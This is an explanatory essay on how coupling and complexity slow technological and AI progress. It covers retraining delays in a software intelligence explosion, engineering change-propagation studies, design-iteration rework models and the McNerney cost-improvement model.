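Discarding all the weights is not always the best remedy. *FIRE* (2026) presents a method of reinitialising a network that aims to restore its ability to learn without losing its knowledge. In its language model experiments, a full reset before a second round of pretraining did worse than continuing with the old weights, even though the old model had lost some plasticity. A restart makes sense only if the developers have the resources to replace the knowledge they discard.

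### How much retraining delays progress

If retraining each new model takes a long time, it could slow an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, estimates the delay. It assumes that AI systems have taken over all AI research and that progress comes from better software. Software is said to double when the same compute achieves twice as much.

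Davidson's median estimate is that, if retraining took no time, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled, though the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Accounting for retraining raises the median estimate to six. Suppose each generation of AI takes ten months of research and two months of training. Five doublings of software halve the research time to five months, but to double the overall pace, developers must also cut training to one month. They can do this by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute.

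The effect on the total time follows from a short calculation. If the first doubling would take τ months at the starting pace, and the pace doubles after every N doublings, software reaches infinity in about

τN / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 τN months

The infinity here comes from the mathematics, since real progress would run into some other limit first. Going from five to six doublings makes the total 20% longer. If the pace would otherwise double after one doubling of software, retraining raises N from one to two and makes the total twice as long. The delay is therefore largest in the scenarios with the fastest progress.

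Davidson also ran a simple simulation, in which retraining causes a much longer delay. It starts just after developers have trained the first AI that can do all AI research. From then on, half of the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to retraining. These are the months until software reaches infinity:

| Doublings before the pace doubles (N) | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 100 days | With retraining, first run of 30 days |
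|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the middle row, retraining makes the explosion about three times as long, 16 months instead of 5, compared with only 20% longer in the first estimate. The first estimate is lower because it assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as software improves, so the runs are already short when progress becomes very fast. The simulation assumes that runs still take 100 days when software progress has suddenly become about ten times as fast as in 2025. New training takes a while to add much to a run that long. After 60 days, the effective amount of training has grown by only 60%, and the AI researchers' productivity grows only in step with it. With a first run of 30 days, retraining makes the explosion about twice as long.

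Retraining therefore matters most if AI takes over research suddenly. In both calculations, progress still accelerates despite retraining, but both assume that developers can shorten their training runs. Using more machines may not shorten them enough. In Berner and colleagues' tests, eight times as much hardware made early training only about 2.5 times as fast. Some improvements, however, such as better prompts and tools, need no retraining.

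In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or slightly more, because the rest of the company's research continues.

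A wait that applies to every new model has a larger effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans, would arrive about four months later if developers always waited 60 days before using a new model for research. The delay is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not independent.

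### How often laboratories restart

Leading laboratories do not retrain from scratch for every release. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was built on the first base model OpenAI had trained from scratch since GPT-4.5 in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* (2026). A base model is what pretraining produces, before later stages turn it into a product. OpenAI released several other models during those 14 months, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, so it seems to have mixed patching with occasional restarts, much as it did with Dota 2.

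Restarts are hard to count across the industry. OpenAI's published loss record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, but some of these may be older models with further training. Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share such data. According to Forethought, the length of a training run is not the main reason for the gaps between leading models. It put a run at about three months in early 2025 and the gaps at one to two years.

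Cotra, Denain and Cunningham date the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss to about February 2026, shortly before GPT-5.5. Retraining from scratch may have brought improvements that patching could not, but more compute or better data could also explain the timing.

### The data and code that survive

Retraining a model is more like growing a new animal than starting a new lineage. The weights are like the body, which develops afresh each time, while the data, code and training recipe are like the genome, which accumulates changes over generations. Orr's model concerns inherited changes, so a cost of complexity could return in the parts that developers carry over from one model to the next.

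Retraining from scratch with the same code repeats the design choices in that code, including those that were never thoroughly tested. Berner and colleagues write that they settled many details of the Dota 2 project, even some large ones, for historical reasons or after only preliminary tests, because thorough experiments were too expensive. For example, they had added a rule that assigned heroes to different parts of the map to stop the agents from crowding together. When they later tested training without the rule, they found it had brought little benefit.

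Parts of a recipe can also depend on each other in ways that show up only when training restarts. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that drops when its owner dies, so an opponent can pick it up. OpenAI Five had no trouble when the researchers added it late in training. When Rerun had the item from the start, the agents could get steadily worse. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the item banned, the agents kept improving. Berner and colleagues suspect that adding the item late had worked because each agent was already learning from its whole team's reward by then.

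But developers can change a recipe more freely than evolution can change a genome. They can read the code, delete a part and test the result on a small model, although the code also takes work to maintain. The core of the recipe may also stay fairly simple. Pachocki argues that developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that this single process is much simpler than a collection of techniques for separate abilities. OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently been improving faster, with no sign that accumulated complexity is slowing the company down, though rising compute could hide the effect.

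The limited number of full-size tests is a more definite constraint. A company that pretrains a new leading model about once a year has few chances to test how all the parts of its recipe work together at that scale, so it has to choose most changes based on smaller experiments. Scaling laws help predict a large model's loss from small ones, but they would not have predicted the trouble with Divine Rapier.

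## How one change forces others in engineered products

Engineers know what a product is for, understand much of the physics behind it, and can often calculate what a change will do before anyone builds it. Their experience with helicopters, cars and large software systems therefore tests whether foresight is enough to escape the cost of complexity. Engineers also develop most products from predecessors rather than from scratch, as Giffin, de Weck and colleagues (2009) point out in *Change propagation analysis in complex technical systems*. AI developers tend to build on earlier work too.

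### How changes spread

Change propagation occurs when a change to one part of a product forces changes to other parts to keep the product working properly. *Multilayer Network Model for Analysis and Management of Change Propagation* (Pasqual and de Weck, 2011) gives the example of an electronic filter that removes high frequencies. Two resistors and two capacitors together determine the filter's cutoff frequency and its quality factor, which describes how it behaves near the cutoff.

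Suppose an engineer has to lower the cutoff frequency from 10 to 5 kilohertz without changing the quality factor, using resistors the company has already ordered. Making the first capacitor four times as large would halve the frequency but double the quality factor, while doing the same to the second would halve both the frequency and the quality factor. The engineer has to double both capacitances, so a change to one capacitor forces a change to the other.

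This is easy because the engineer has a formula for the whole filter, but nobody has such a formula for a helicopter. According to a review by Brahma and Wynn (2023), *Concepts of change propagation analysis in engineering design*, predicting how changes spread is especially hard when a design has many tightly integrated parts, or when different specialists or companies each know only some of them.

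### The design structure matrix

Engineers often record these dependencies in a design structure matrix, a table showing where a change to one part of a product can affect another. Its rows and columns list the same parts. The matrix below, for a hairdryer, comes from Brahma, Wynn and Isaksson (2026), *Change Propagation Analysis Considering Design Margins*. Each number is the designers' estimate of the chance that a change to the part at the top of the column directly forces a change to the part at the left of the row.

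| Affected part | Fan | Motor | Heating unit | Casing | Control system | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | – | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | | 0.3 |
| Motor | 0.6 | – | | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Heating unit | 0.6 | | – | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Casing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | – | | 0.3 |
| Control system | 0.6 | | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | |
| Power supply | | 0.3 | 0.3 | | | – |

In 2004, Clarkson, Simons and Eckert published a method for using such a matrix to predict indirect effects. The method grew out of a study at Westland Helicopters, which partly redesigned its EH101 for each new customer. Cambridge Advanced Modeller's *Change prediction for an EH101 helicopter* explains that balance and vibration link many of the helicopter's systems, and that a fully modular design would have cost too much.

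The method works as follows:

1. For each pair of parts, engineers estimate the likelihood that a change spreads directly from one to the other. They also estimate its impact, meaning how much of the second part they would have to redesign, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Multiplying the likelihoods along a route gives the chance that a change travels the whole way.
3. Multiplying this by the impact of the last step gives the risk from that route.
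4. The combined risk is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…, where each r is the risk that arrives through a different neighbouring part.

A change to the hairdryer's power supply can reach the casing directly or through other parts. These are the routes with at most one part in between:

| Route from power supply to casing | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Through the motor | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
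| Through the heating unit | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Through the fan | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| All four combined | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The chance of having to change the casing is about 96% when indirect routes are included, compared with 30% from the direct link alone. The method treats the routes as independent, so it overstates the total chance if the same large changes tend to spread along all of them. Even so, most of the risk in this small product comes from indirect effects.

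### Margins, absorbers and multipliers

A change stops spreading when it reaches a part that can accommodate it. Designers allow for this by adding spare capacity, called margins, such as extra space inside a casing or a motor that can tolerate more heat than it needs to. Parts that receive changes without passing them on are called absorbers, and parts that pass on more changes than they receive are called multipliers.

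Giffin and colleagues use an index to measure how much a part absorbs or multiplies changes. The index is the number of changes the part passes on minus the number it receives, divided by the sum of the two. It runs from −1 for a pure absorber to +1 for a pure multiplier. A part that receives 10 changes and causes 30 elsewhere scores (30 − 10)/40, or +0.5.

Brahma and colleagues add margins to the 2004 method by multiplying the probability of each indirect route by the chance that the incoming change is too large for the part in the middle to absorb. If the hairdryer's fan, motor and heating unit could each absorb half of all incoming changes, the chance that a new power supply affects the casing would fall from 96% to 74%. If they could each absorb nine in ten, it would fall to 41%. The direct link between the power supply and the casing would remain, because no part lies between them to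 absorb the change.

Margins add cost, weight and bulk, so designers can't put them everywhere. Brahma and colleagues describe earlier work by Long and Ferguson in which each modification uses up some of this spare capacity, making later changes more likely to spread. *Unpleasant surprises in the design of complex products*, based on case studies at an aerospace and an automotive company, lists insufficient margins as one of three main conditions under which changes spread. A product can therefore become harder to change as modifications accumulate, even if it gains no parts.

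### Eight years of changes to a sensor system

The best data on real projects come from a large sensor system, mostly software, whose hardware and software are spread around the world. Giffin and colleagues analysed 41,500 change requests that its engineers made over eight years and traced them to 46 areas of the system.

The engineers implemented only 48.2% of the proposed changes. Rejecting a proposal usually costs much less than making the change and finding out that it was a mistake, which is one way foresight helps. But we can't tell from this figure why they rejected the others, or how often they were right.

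They also failed to foresee many problems. Giffin and colleagues found ripples of change, but the peak came late in the project, whereas earlier researchers had predicted that changes would die down as a project went on. The peak consisted largely of rework that the engineers discovered they needed only when they joined the subsystems and tested them. Similarly, OpenAI's problem with Divine Rapier appeared only when the item was present from the start of a full training run.

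However, most changes did not spread at all. Pasqual and de Weck studied the same project and found 36,184 changes that no earlier change had caused. Of these, 33,152 caused no further changes. Only five led to a chain of five generations, and none led to a longer one. One likely reason is that 80% of the changes were small, scoring 0 or 1 on a scale from 0 to 5. An earlier study of Westland Helicopters also found that changes rarely spread beyond four generations, but changes there seldom occurred alone. How far changes spread seems to depend heavily on the product.

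When changes did spread in the sensor system, the design structure matrix did not reliably show where they went. In 22% of cases, a change in one area caused a change in another that had no recorded link to it. Most of these changes skipped over one area that did not have to change. Missing links in the matrix could explain this only if there were 192 of them, which Pasqual and de Weck think unlikely.

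One of the project's lead engineers had another explanation. Under deadline pressure, people often ignored the intended structure to get a quick solution. For example, they might add a setting to a shared file that their part of the system was not supposed to use. This created a new dependency that was not in the matrix, so the engineers' own work was making their map of the system less accurate.

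Better prediction methods have not solved the problem. For *Design Change Propagation in Complex Systems*, Willis (2023) interviewed 32 experienced technical professionals and concluded that the unpredicted spread of design changes remains a large problem in industry. Most of their organisations had no standard formal approach to it, and people relied heavily on informal conversations with colleagues. Time pressure sometimes kept them from using better tools.

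Engineers often misjudge the total effort as well. *Collaboration and complexity* (Grogan and de Weck, 2016) cites an analysis of surveys in which 60–80% of software projects overran their budgets or schedules, typically by 30–40%. But this is weak evidence that complexity causes overruns, because projects also overrun when managers are too optimistic, lose funding or deliberately understate the cost.

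### When rework creates more rework

Changes that spread can return to where they started. If a camera's shutter and body each have to fit the other, neither designer can finish first, so both must guess, compare results and revise. Smith and Eppinger (1997) modeled this process mathematically in *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*. In their simplified camera project, the tasks of designing the shutter, viewfinder, body and film mechanism form a loop. The lens and its housing can follow in sequence, because neither depends on the results of the loop.

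The model uses a design structure matrix, A, in which the rows and columns are tasks. The entry in row i and column j is the amount of rework on task i that one unit of work on task j creates. The list u contains the work in the first round, with a 1 for each task. The second round of work is then Au, the third is A²u, and so on. Adding up all the rounds gives

total work = u + Au + A²u + … = (I − A)⁻¹u

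where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose a project has two tasks, where completing the second creates 20% rework on the first, and completing the first creates 40% rework on the second. After the initial round, 0.2 of the first task and 0.4 of the second must be redone. Doing that work leaves 0.08 of each to redo, and the next round leaves 0.016 and 0.032. In total, the first task takes about 1.30 times its original work and the second about 1.52 times.

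The total is finite only if the largest eigenvalue of A is below 1. Once the process has settled into a pattern, each round multiplies the remaining work by roughly this eigenvalue. It is about 0.28 for the two tasks, so the work shrinks quickly. At 0.9 the work would shrink slowly, and above 1 each round would create more work than it finished. The matrix can also help managers find the cause of a delay. As *Advanced Numerical DSM techniques* explains, the eigenvector for a large eigenvalue identifies the tasks responsible for most of the slow rework.

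The number of tasks matters a great deal when each one depends on all the others. Suppose every task causes just 5% rework in every other. With n tasks, each round leaves 0.05(n − 1) times as much work as the one before, so the total for each task is 1/(1 − 0.05(n − 1)):

| Tasks | Rework in the second round | Total work per task | Total for the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25% | 1.33 | 8 |
| 11 | 50% | 2 | 22 |
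| 17 | 80% | 5 | 85 |
| 20 | 95% | 20 | 400 |
| 21 | 100% | No limit | No limit |

Going from 17 tasks to 20 makes the project nearly five times as much work. At 21 tasks, every round creates as much rework as it completes, so the design never settles. This cost of complexity is more severe than Orr's, in which additional traits slow adaptation but don't stop it.

The result is different if each task depends on a fixed number of neighbours. With ten neighbours per task and 5% rework from each, every round leaves half as much work as the previous one. The total is then twice the initial work, whether the project has 11 tasks or 11,000, so work grows only in proportion to the project's size. The danger comes from the number and strength of each task's dependencies.

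The request counts suggest that the sensor project was far from the point of no convergence. If 36,184 of the 41,551 requests had no parent, the other 5,367 resulted from earlier ones. On average, each request therefore led to about 0.13 others, and each initiating change produced about 1.15 requests, counting itself. These averages treat a tiny correction the same as a major redesign and may hide a few tightly coupled areas where changes spread much more.

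Smith and Eppinger's model also assumes that the team works on all the coupled tasks in every round and that the rework percentages never change. In practice, people learn as they go and stop when the result is good enough. These simplifications matter most near the limit of convergence. Smith and Eppinger take a process that never converges to mean that no design can meet the specifications or that the designers refuse to compromise. They think this is unlikely in routine projects, where a team can usually relax a requirement. For a product at the edge of what is possible, the team may therefore have to accept a worse design for the process to converge.

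### Teams that overcorrect

Coupled projects can also go wrong because everyone reacts sensibly to outdated information. Suppose two teams are designing parts that must share 100 litres of space, and their first designs total 120 litres. Each team sees the 20-litre excess and cuts its own part by 20, so the total falls to 80. Each then sees 20 litres of free space and adds 20, returning the total to 120. With three teams, the error doubles each time, so the total goes from 120 to 60 and then to 180.

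Mihm, Loch and Huchzermeier (2003), in *Problem-Solving Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects*, studied this kind of behaviour with a mathematical model and simulations. They showed that a project can oscillate or drift towards designs that perform badly even when each component is simple, as long as the components depend on one another.

The remedies they derive include dividing the product into modules, communicating decisions immediately and sharing preliminary information. In the example, the teams could solve the problem in one step if each knew what the other would do. Two teams would each cut 10 litres, and three would each cut a third of the 20. Each team fully understands its own part but needs to foresee what the others will change.

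### Experiments on coupled design

In 2002, Hirschi and Frey separated the effect of coupling from the effects of deadlines, budgets and office politics by giving people small abstract design problems on a computer. Grogan and de Weck extended their work with ten groups of three volunteers, mostly from engineering programmes at MIT.

The volunteers moved sliders, which represented design choices, until a set of outputs reached their targets. In the uncoupled tasks, each slider controlled one output. In the coupled tasks, each output depended on several sliders, so correcting one output could push others off target. The outputs were weighted sums of the slider settings, but the volunteers couldn't see the weights or any numbers. In some tasks, two or three people controlled different sliders and could talk but not look at each other's screens.

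These are the median times in seconds:

| Number of sliders | Uncoupled, one person | Coupled, one person | Coupled, two people | Coupled, three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | 13.8 | 30.6 | |
| 3 | 13.7 | 36.8 | 127.8 | 132.1 |
| 4 | 14.9 | 105.9 | 341.0 | 652.8 |
| 6 | 27.6 | | | |

After allowing for practice and differences between groups, Grogan and de Weck estimated that each additional coupled variable multiplied the time needed to complete a task by 2.85, compared with the factor of 3.4 that Hirschi and Frey had found. Each additional uncoupled variable multiplied it by only 1.31, which was close to linear growth over the small range in the experiment. Practice roughly halved the completion time from the first task to the last.

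On coupled tasks of the same size, teams of three took about five times as long as one person working alone, so they used about 15 times as much working time in total. Grogan and de Weck treat this as an extreme case because they deliberately made communication difficult, whereas real teams can share drawings and calculations.

A computer program given all the weights can solve the same problems with far less effort. A standard method for solving equations needs about 2N³/3 arithmetic operations for N variables, which is 43 for four variables, 667 for ten and about 5,300 for twenty. If human times kept growing by a factor of 2.85 with each added variable, one person would need about 16 hours for ten variables and more than 60 years for twenty. Nobody has tested people on such large problems, and they would surely look for another method long before then. Doubling the problem from ten variables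 to twenty multiplies the program's work by eight and the extrapolated human time by about 35,000.

The steep growth probably has more to do with human memory than with the problem itself. Grogan and de Weck mention one explanation, that a person can keep only a few interacting quantities in mind at once. Effort grows less steeply in other kinds of design work. In a study they cite, people assembled models of molecules, and the effort grew with the 1.48th power of a measure of complexity. Doubling the complexity therefore multiplied the effort by about 2.8, however complex the model already was.

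### What this means for an AI designer

An AI designer may not have this human limitation. Like an engineer with a spreadsheet, it can write down the couplings and solve the equations. If the problem is as simple as the one in the experiment, it doesn't need to know the couplings in advance, because it can find all the weights by moving each slider once and recording the effect on every output. With 20 variables, that would take 20 tests and a few thousand operations.

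The tests are the harder part in real AI research. Suppose a training recipe has 100 settings that might affect one another. Measuring the effect of each separately would take 100 training runs, plus a baseline run. Unlike the weights in the experiment, these effects may change as the recipe changes, so the developers would have to repeat some measurements. Backpropagation makes such separate tests unnecessary for a model's parameters, but not for most choices in the recipe.

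An AI that could read an entire codebase before each change would have an advantage over the sensor system's engineers. It could find undocumented links and update the design structure matrix whenever someone took a shortcut. This should prevent some of the surprises during integration, though not those that depend on how the parts behave together at runtime. Dividing the work among many AI agents could bring back the problems of human teams, unless the agents share what they know more fully than the volunteers could.

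Smith and Eppinger distinguish between speeding up each round of design and reducing the number of rounds. An AI that works 100 times as fast as a human team would finish the 17-task project in a hundredth of the time, but it would still do five times the original work. With 22 tasks, it would produce rework faster but never finish.

Foresight helps in a different way, by reducing how much rework each task causes in another. If better predictions cut that rework from 5% to 2.5%, the project would stop converging at 41 tasks instead of 21. So when every task depends on every other, designers must roughly halve the rework from each dependency every time the number of tasks doubles. The same level of foresight is enough for a project of any size if each task depends on a fixed number of others.

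## Coupling and the long-run rate of technological improvement

Coupling may also affect how quickly a technology improves over decades. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Researchers have since found similar curves for solar cells, transistors and many other products, but some technologies improve much faster than others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) proposed a model in which coupling explains much of the difference.

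### How the model works

In the model, a technology has n parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part affects d parts, counting itself, so d measures coupling. Each attempt at improvement has four steps:

1. The innovator picks a part at random.
2. The innovator looks up which parts it affects in the design structure matrix.
3. Each of these d parts, including the one picked, gets a new random cost.
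4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, the innovator keeps them. Otherwise the old costs stay.

For example, a factory might replace a forklift with a conveyor belt. This changes the cost of moving boxes and of the steps before and after, so the belt is worth keeping only if the total cost falls.

The chance of drawing a cost below c for a single part is proportional to c^γ when c is small. The exponent γ measures how hard it is to improve one part. When γ = 1, all costs between zero and the maximum are equally likely.

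When the cost of a single part with γ = 1 has fallen to 10% of the maximum, one draw in ten lowers it further, and each successful draw halves it on average. At 1% of the maximum, a successful draw still halves the cost on average, but only one draw in 100 succeeds. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many draws as the one before, and the average cost after t draws is 1/(1 + t).

Coupling makes success much rarer, because several random costs have to be low at the same time. If a change affects four parts and each is at 10% of its maximum, about one attempt in 940 succeeds. At 1%, it is one in 9.4 million. In general, the chance of success is proportional to c^(γd), while a success still removes the same fraction of the cost on average. The average change per attempt is therefore

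dc/dt ≈ −k × c^(γd) × c

where k is a constant. After many attempts, the solution is

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

With γ = 1, this gives the following values:

| Coupling (d) | Cost after doubling the attempts | Fall in cost from ten times the attempts | Increase in attempts for a tenfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10-fold | 10 times |
| 2 | 71% | 3.2-fold | 100 times |
| 3 | 79% | 2.2-fold | 1,000 times |
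| 4 | 84% | 1.8-fold | 10,000 times |
| 10 | 93% | 1.3-fold | 10 billion times |

In historical data, each doubling of production commonly lowers the cost to about 80% of its previous level, which corresponds to γd of about 3. But a cost curve alone is not enough to determine γ and d separately, because three coupled parts that are easy to improve can produce the same exponent as one independent part that is hard to improve.

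The number of parts, n, affects only k, not the exponent. k is proportional to 1/n because each attempt involves only one small group of parts. A technology with ten times as many parts therefore needs ten times as many attempts for the same percentage fall in cost, or the same number of attempts per part. Orr's model cannot separate the effects of size and coupling because it assumes that every mutation affects every trait, which makes d equal to n.

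### Bottleneck parts

In real products, some parts affect many others and some affect few. The part that affects the most others does not necessarily hold back the whole technology, because there may be another way to improve it. Suppose changing part A disturbs four parts, but changing part B disturbs only B and A. An innovator can then improve A by changing B, so A improves as if d were 2.

In the long run, the rate of improvement depends on the part whose easiest route to improvement disturbs the most parts. McNerney and colleagues call the number of parts disturbed the design complexity, d\*, and it replaces d in the exponent. Reducing coupling elsewhere in the product does not change the long-run rate.

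In one simulated design with seven parts, four parts tied as the worst bottleneck with a value of 2, and the total cost fell fairly steadily. In another, a single part had a value of 4 and the next worst had 2. As the other parts became cheap, the worst part came to make up most of the total cost. The total then stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply on the rare occasions when an attempt to improve that part succeeded. A long plateau in cost is therefore weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit.

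### Assumptions behind the power law

The model is hard to compare with real technologies because nobody records every attempt at improvement, so researchers have to use production, spending or time as a substitute for the number of attempts. The value of d also depends on how finely engineers divide the product, since a matrix of whole systems, such as a car's electrical and fuel systems, will differ from a matrix of individual components. The model also assumes that the links between parts never change. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) adds that models of this kind explain why repeated attempts follow power laws, but not why some people's attempts keep improving while others' stagnate.

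The model also assumes, less obviously, that every attempt draws new costs from scratch, however good the current design is. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that basing attempts on the current design could alter the model's predictions. If each attempt instead changed the current costs by a random percentage, the chance of success would not shrink as the cost fell, and each halving would take about as many attempts as the last. Fisher's model without drift behaves this way when mutations are always the best size. Coupling therefore produces the steep diminishing returns in the table only when combined with fresh draws.

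### What foresight changes

The model's innovators also search blindly. McNerney and colleagues write that an intelligent designer should do better, but do not calculate how much better. The calculation below follows from their formula but does not appear in their paper.

Suppose a designer can predict the results of K candidate changes and pays to try only the best one. If the predictions are correct, each trial does roughly the work of K blind attempts, so Kt replaces t:

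c ∝ (Kt)^(−1/(γd)) = K^(−1/(γd)) × t^(−1/(γd))

Screening K candidates per trial divides the cost by K^(1/(γd)) and leaves the exponent unchanged. With γ = 1 and 1,000 candidates per trial, the cost after a given number of trials is 1,000 times lower at d = 1, but only 5.6 times lower at d = 4. Screening a million candidates per trial would make it 32 times lower at d = 4. Mistaken predictions would reduce these gains, because the designer would sometimes choose a candidate that only looked good.

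Whatever the value of d, a designer who screens 1,000 candidates still reaches any given cost with about a thousandth of the trials, which saves a lot of time. But this is a one-time gain, and further improvement becomes harder at the same rate as before unless K keeps growing or d falls.

For a technology with d = 4 to improve as fast as an uncoupled one, K must grow in proportion to t³, so the designer has to screen 1,000 times as many candidates each time the number of trials rises tenfold. It is uncertain whether foresight can grow that fast.

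Lowering d can achieve the same result with much less screening. Ignoring constant factors, a million blind attempts reduce the cost 32-fold at d = 4 and 1,000-fold at d = 2. A designer who kept d at 4 would have to screen a million candidates per trial to match the 1,000-fold reduction. In MIT News's 2011 announcement of the model's publication, the economist Koen Frenken similarly recommended spending part of research budgets on simplifying existing technologies, so that people learn faster how to improve them.

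The calculation applies only to foresight that works by screening random candidates. A designer who can compute a good change directly does not need to draw candidates. This is possible in Grogan and de Weck's slider problems and for the parameters of a neural network. Developers cannot compute good choices of training data or network design in this way, so screening better describes how they make those choices.

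### An early debate about self-improving AI

In 2011, the forum discussion *The greater a technology's complexity, the more slowly it improves?* opened with a post about whether the slowdown in the model would also affect an AI that tried to improve itself. The post quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who compares minds to cities full of "parts that depend intricately on each other". Hanson thinks both improve best in small steps, because nobody knows enough to manage a vast redesign.

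One commenter objected that human brains stay at the same level while working on increasingly complicated technologies, whereas an AI's "brain" would grow with the complexity. Another answered that enlarging the AI's brain is itself a complicated problem. A commenter also asked how far modular design could reduce the slowdown.

These replies correspond to the two ways of changing the exponent. A growing brain would raise K, and modular design would lower d. The objection that the brain would grow is incomplete without a growth rate. With γ = 1 and d = 4, each halving of cost takes 16 times as many attempts as the last. To keep a steady pace, an AI would have to screen 16 times as many candidates per trial after each halving, or run its trials 16 times as fast. No one in the discussion gave such figures, and one participant asked whether anyone had a mathematical description of self-improvement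 that accounted for its own complexity.

### When the number of attempts grows

A technology can also keep improving at a steady rate if people make more and more attempts. Basnet and Magee (2016) added this to the model in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*. They treat each new idea as an attempt and assume that inventors find new ideas by combining old ones. If inventors pair each idea with one other in each period, and a quarter of the pairs produce a new idea, the stock of ideas grows by 12.5% per period.

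When attempts grow exponentially, the power law implies exponential improvement at a rate proportional to 1/d. Suppose the total number of attempts doubles every year and γ = 1. The cost then halves every year at d = 1 and every four years at d = 4. Coupling lowers the rate of improvement in this case, but the rate stays constant over time. A sceptic about an intelligence explosion would therefore also have to argue that attempts will stop growing exponentially, or that AI systems will become more coupled.

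Attempts could stop multiplying if ideas ran out. Ten basic ideas allow only 1,023 combinations if no combination repeats an idea. In some of Basnet and Magee's simulations, inventors used up the available combinations and had to wait for a new basic idea from science. Growth in the slowest of these runs averaged only a third of the normal rate.

### A test on 27 technologies

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested whether technologies with more coupling improve more slowly. They compared 27 technologies, including batteries, aircraft and MRI scanners, whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year. They could not measure coupling directly, because they found a design structure matrix for only one technology with a known rate of improvement.

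Basnet and Magee used patents instead, because inventors often describe the conflicts and side effects that their invention is meant to solve. After reading 60 patents from five technologies, they listed 30 candidate words that might signal such problems and kept six: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "failure", "disadvantage" and "overcome". They rejected "problem" because 42% of its uses had nothing to do with interactions between parts. They then counted the six words in about 100 highly cited patents for each technology and divided by the total number of words.

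Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56 (p = 0.002). When Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation on 20 random selections of 14 technologies, the correlation was always between 0.41 and 0.81.

A correlation of 0.56 means the word count accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. Basnet and Magee expected other factors, especially scaling, to affect the rates too. For example, halving every dimension of a transistor raises the computing speed available in a given volume about eightfold, and few other products gain so much from a change in size.

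The larger weakness is that the word counts reflect the problems inventors chose to mention, and nobody has checked these counts against design structure matrices. Aircraft ranked as the most coupled technology, which is plausible, but CT and MRI scanners ranked among the least coupled, which is surprising for such intricate machines. Inventors in slow-moving fields may also write more about disadvantages and failures because their problems have stayed unsolved for longer, in which case slow progress would cause the high word count. The random selections do not fix these problems, because they all use the same counts. The test is therefore moderate evidence that coupling slows improvement, but it provides little evidence about the exact form of the relationship.

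### Chips and mechanical systems

The engineer Daniel Whitney offers a physical reason why some technologies are more coupled than others. Whitney (2005), in *Physical Limits to Modularity*, compares computer chips with mechanical products. The figures for people and years are Whitney's rough estimates, and the last column multiplies them:

| Product | Parts | People | Years | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
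| Microprocessor | 3 million | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| Car | 10,000 | 750–1,500 | 4 | 3,000–6,000 |
| Airliner | 3 million | 5,000 | 5 | 25,000 |

The microprocessor has 300 times as many parts as the car but took far less work. Whitney attributes this to how little power a chip needs to process information, which lets one part send a signal to the next without the second affecting the first. Each part therefore behaves the same way in a chip as it does alone, so designers can test a small set of standard parts once and combine them by the million. Small errors also disappear, because a chip that represents 0 and 1 by 0 and 5 volts reads anything below half a volt as 0.

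A mechanical system has to transmit large amounts of power, and its side effects, such as heat and vibration, can be powerful too. A turbine and a propeller each affect how the other runs, so engineers have to design them together. Mechanical parts also do several jobs at once to save weight and space. The case of a car's automatic transmission holds the gears in position, contains the oil, reduces noise and supports part of the suspension. Giving each job its own part would make the car too big and heavy.

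Chips have become more like mechanical systems as designers have demanded more of them. Whitney dates the golden age of modular chip design to about 1978–1990. After that, standard parts wasted too much space, and conductors were so close together that designers again had to consider their electrical effects on each other. Heat then became a serious problem, and it spreads even between parts that designers did not connect.

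### Which of the two AI resembles

One might expect AI systems to resemble chips because both process information, and the ordinary software around a model often does. Programmers can define what passes between two pieces of code and test each piece separately. But the engineers of the sensor system showed how easily people add undocumented links under pressure.

A trained network is more like the transmission case. Each neuron serves several features because, as in that case, sharing saves resources. Gao and colleagues' sparse models separate features more cleanly but need far more compute. ReLU filters out small errors much as a chip's voltage threshold does, but it works well only when few features are active at once.

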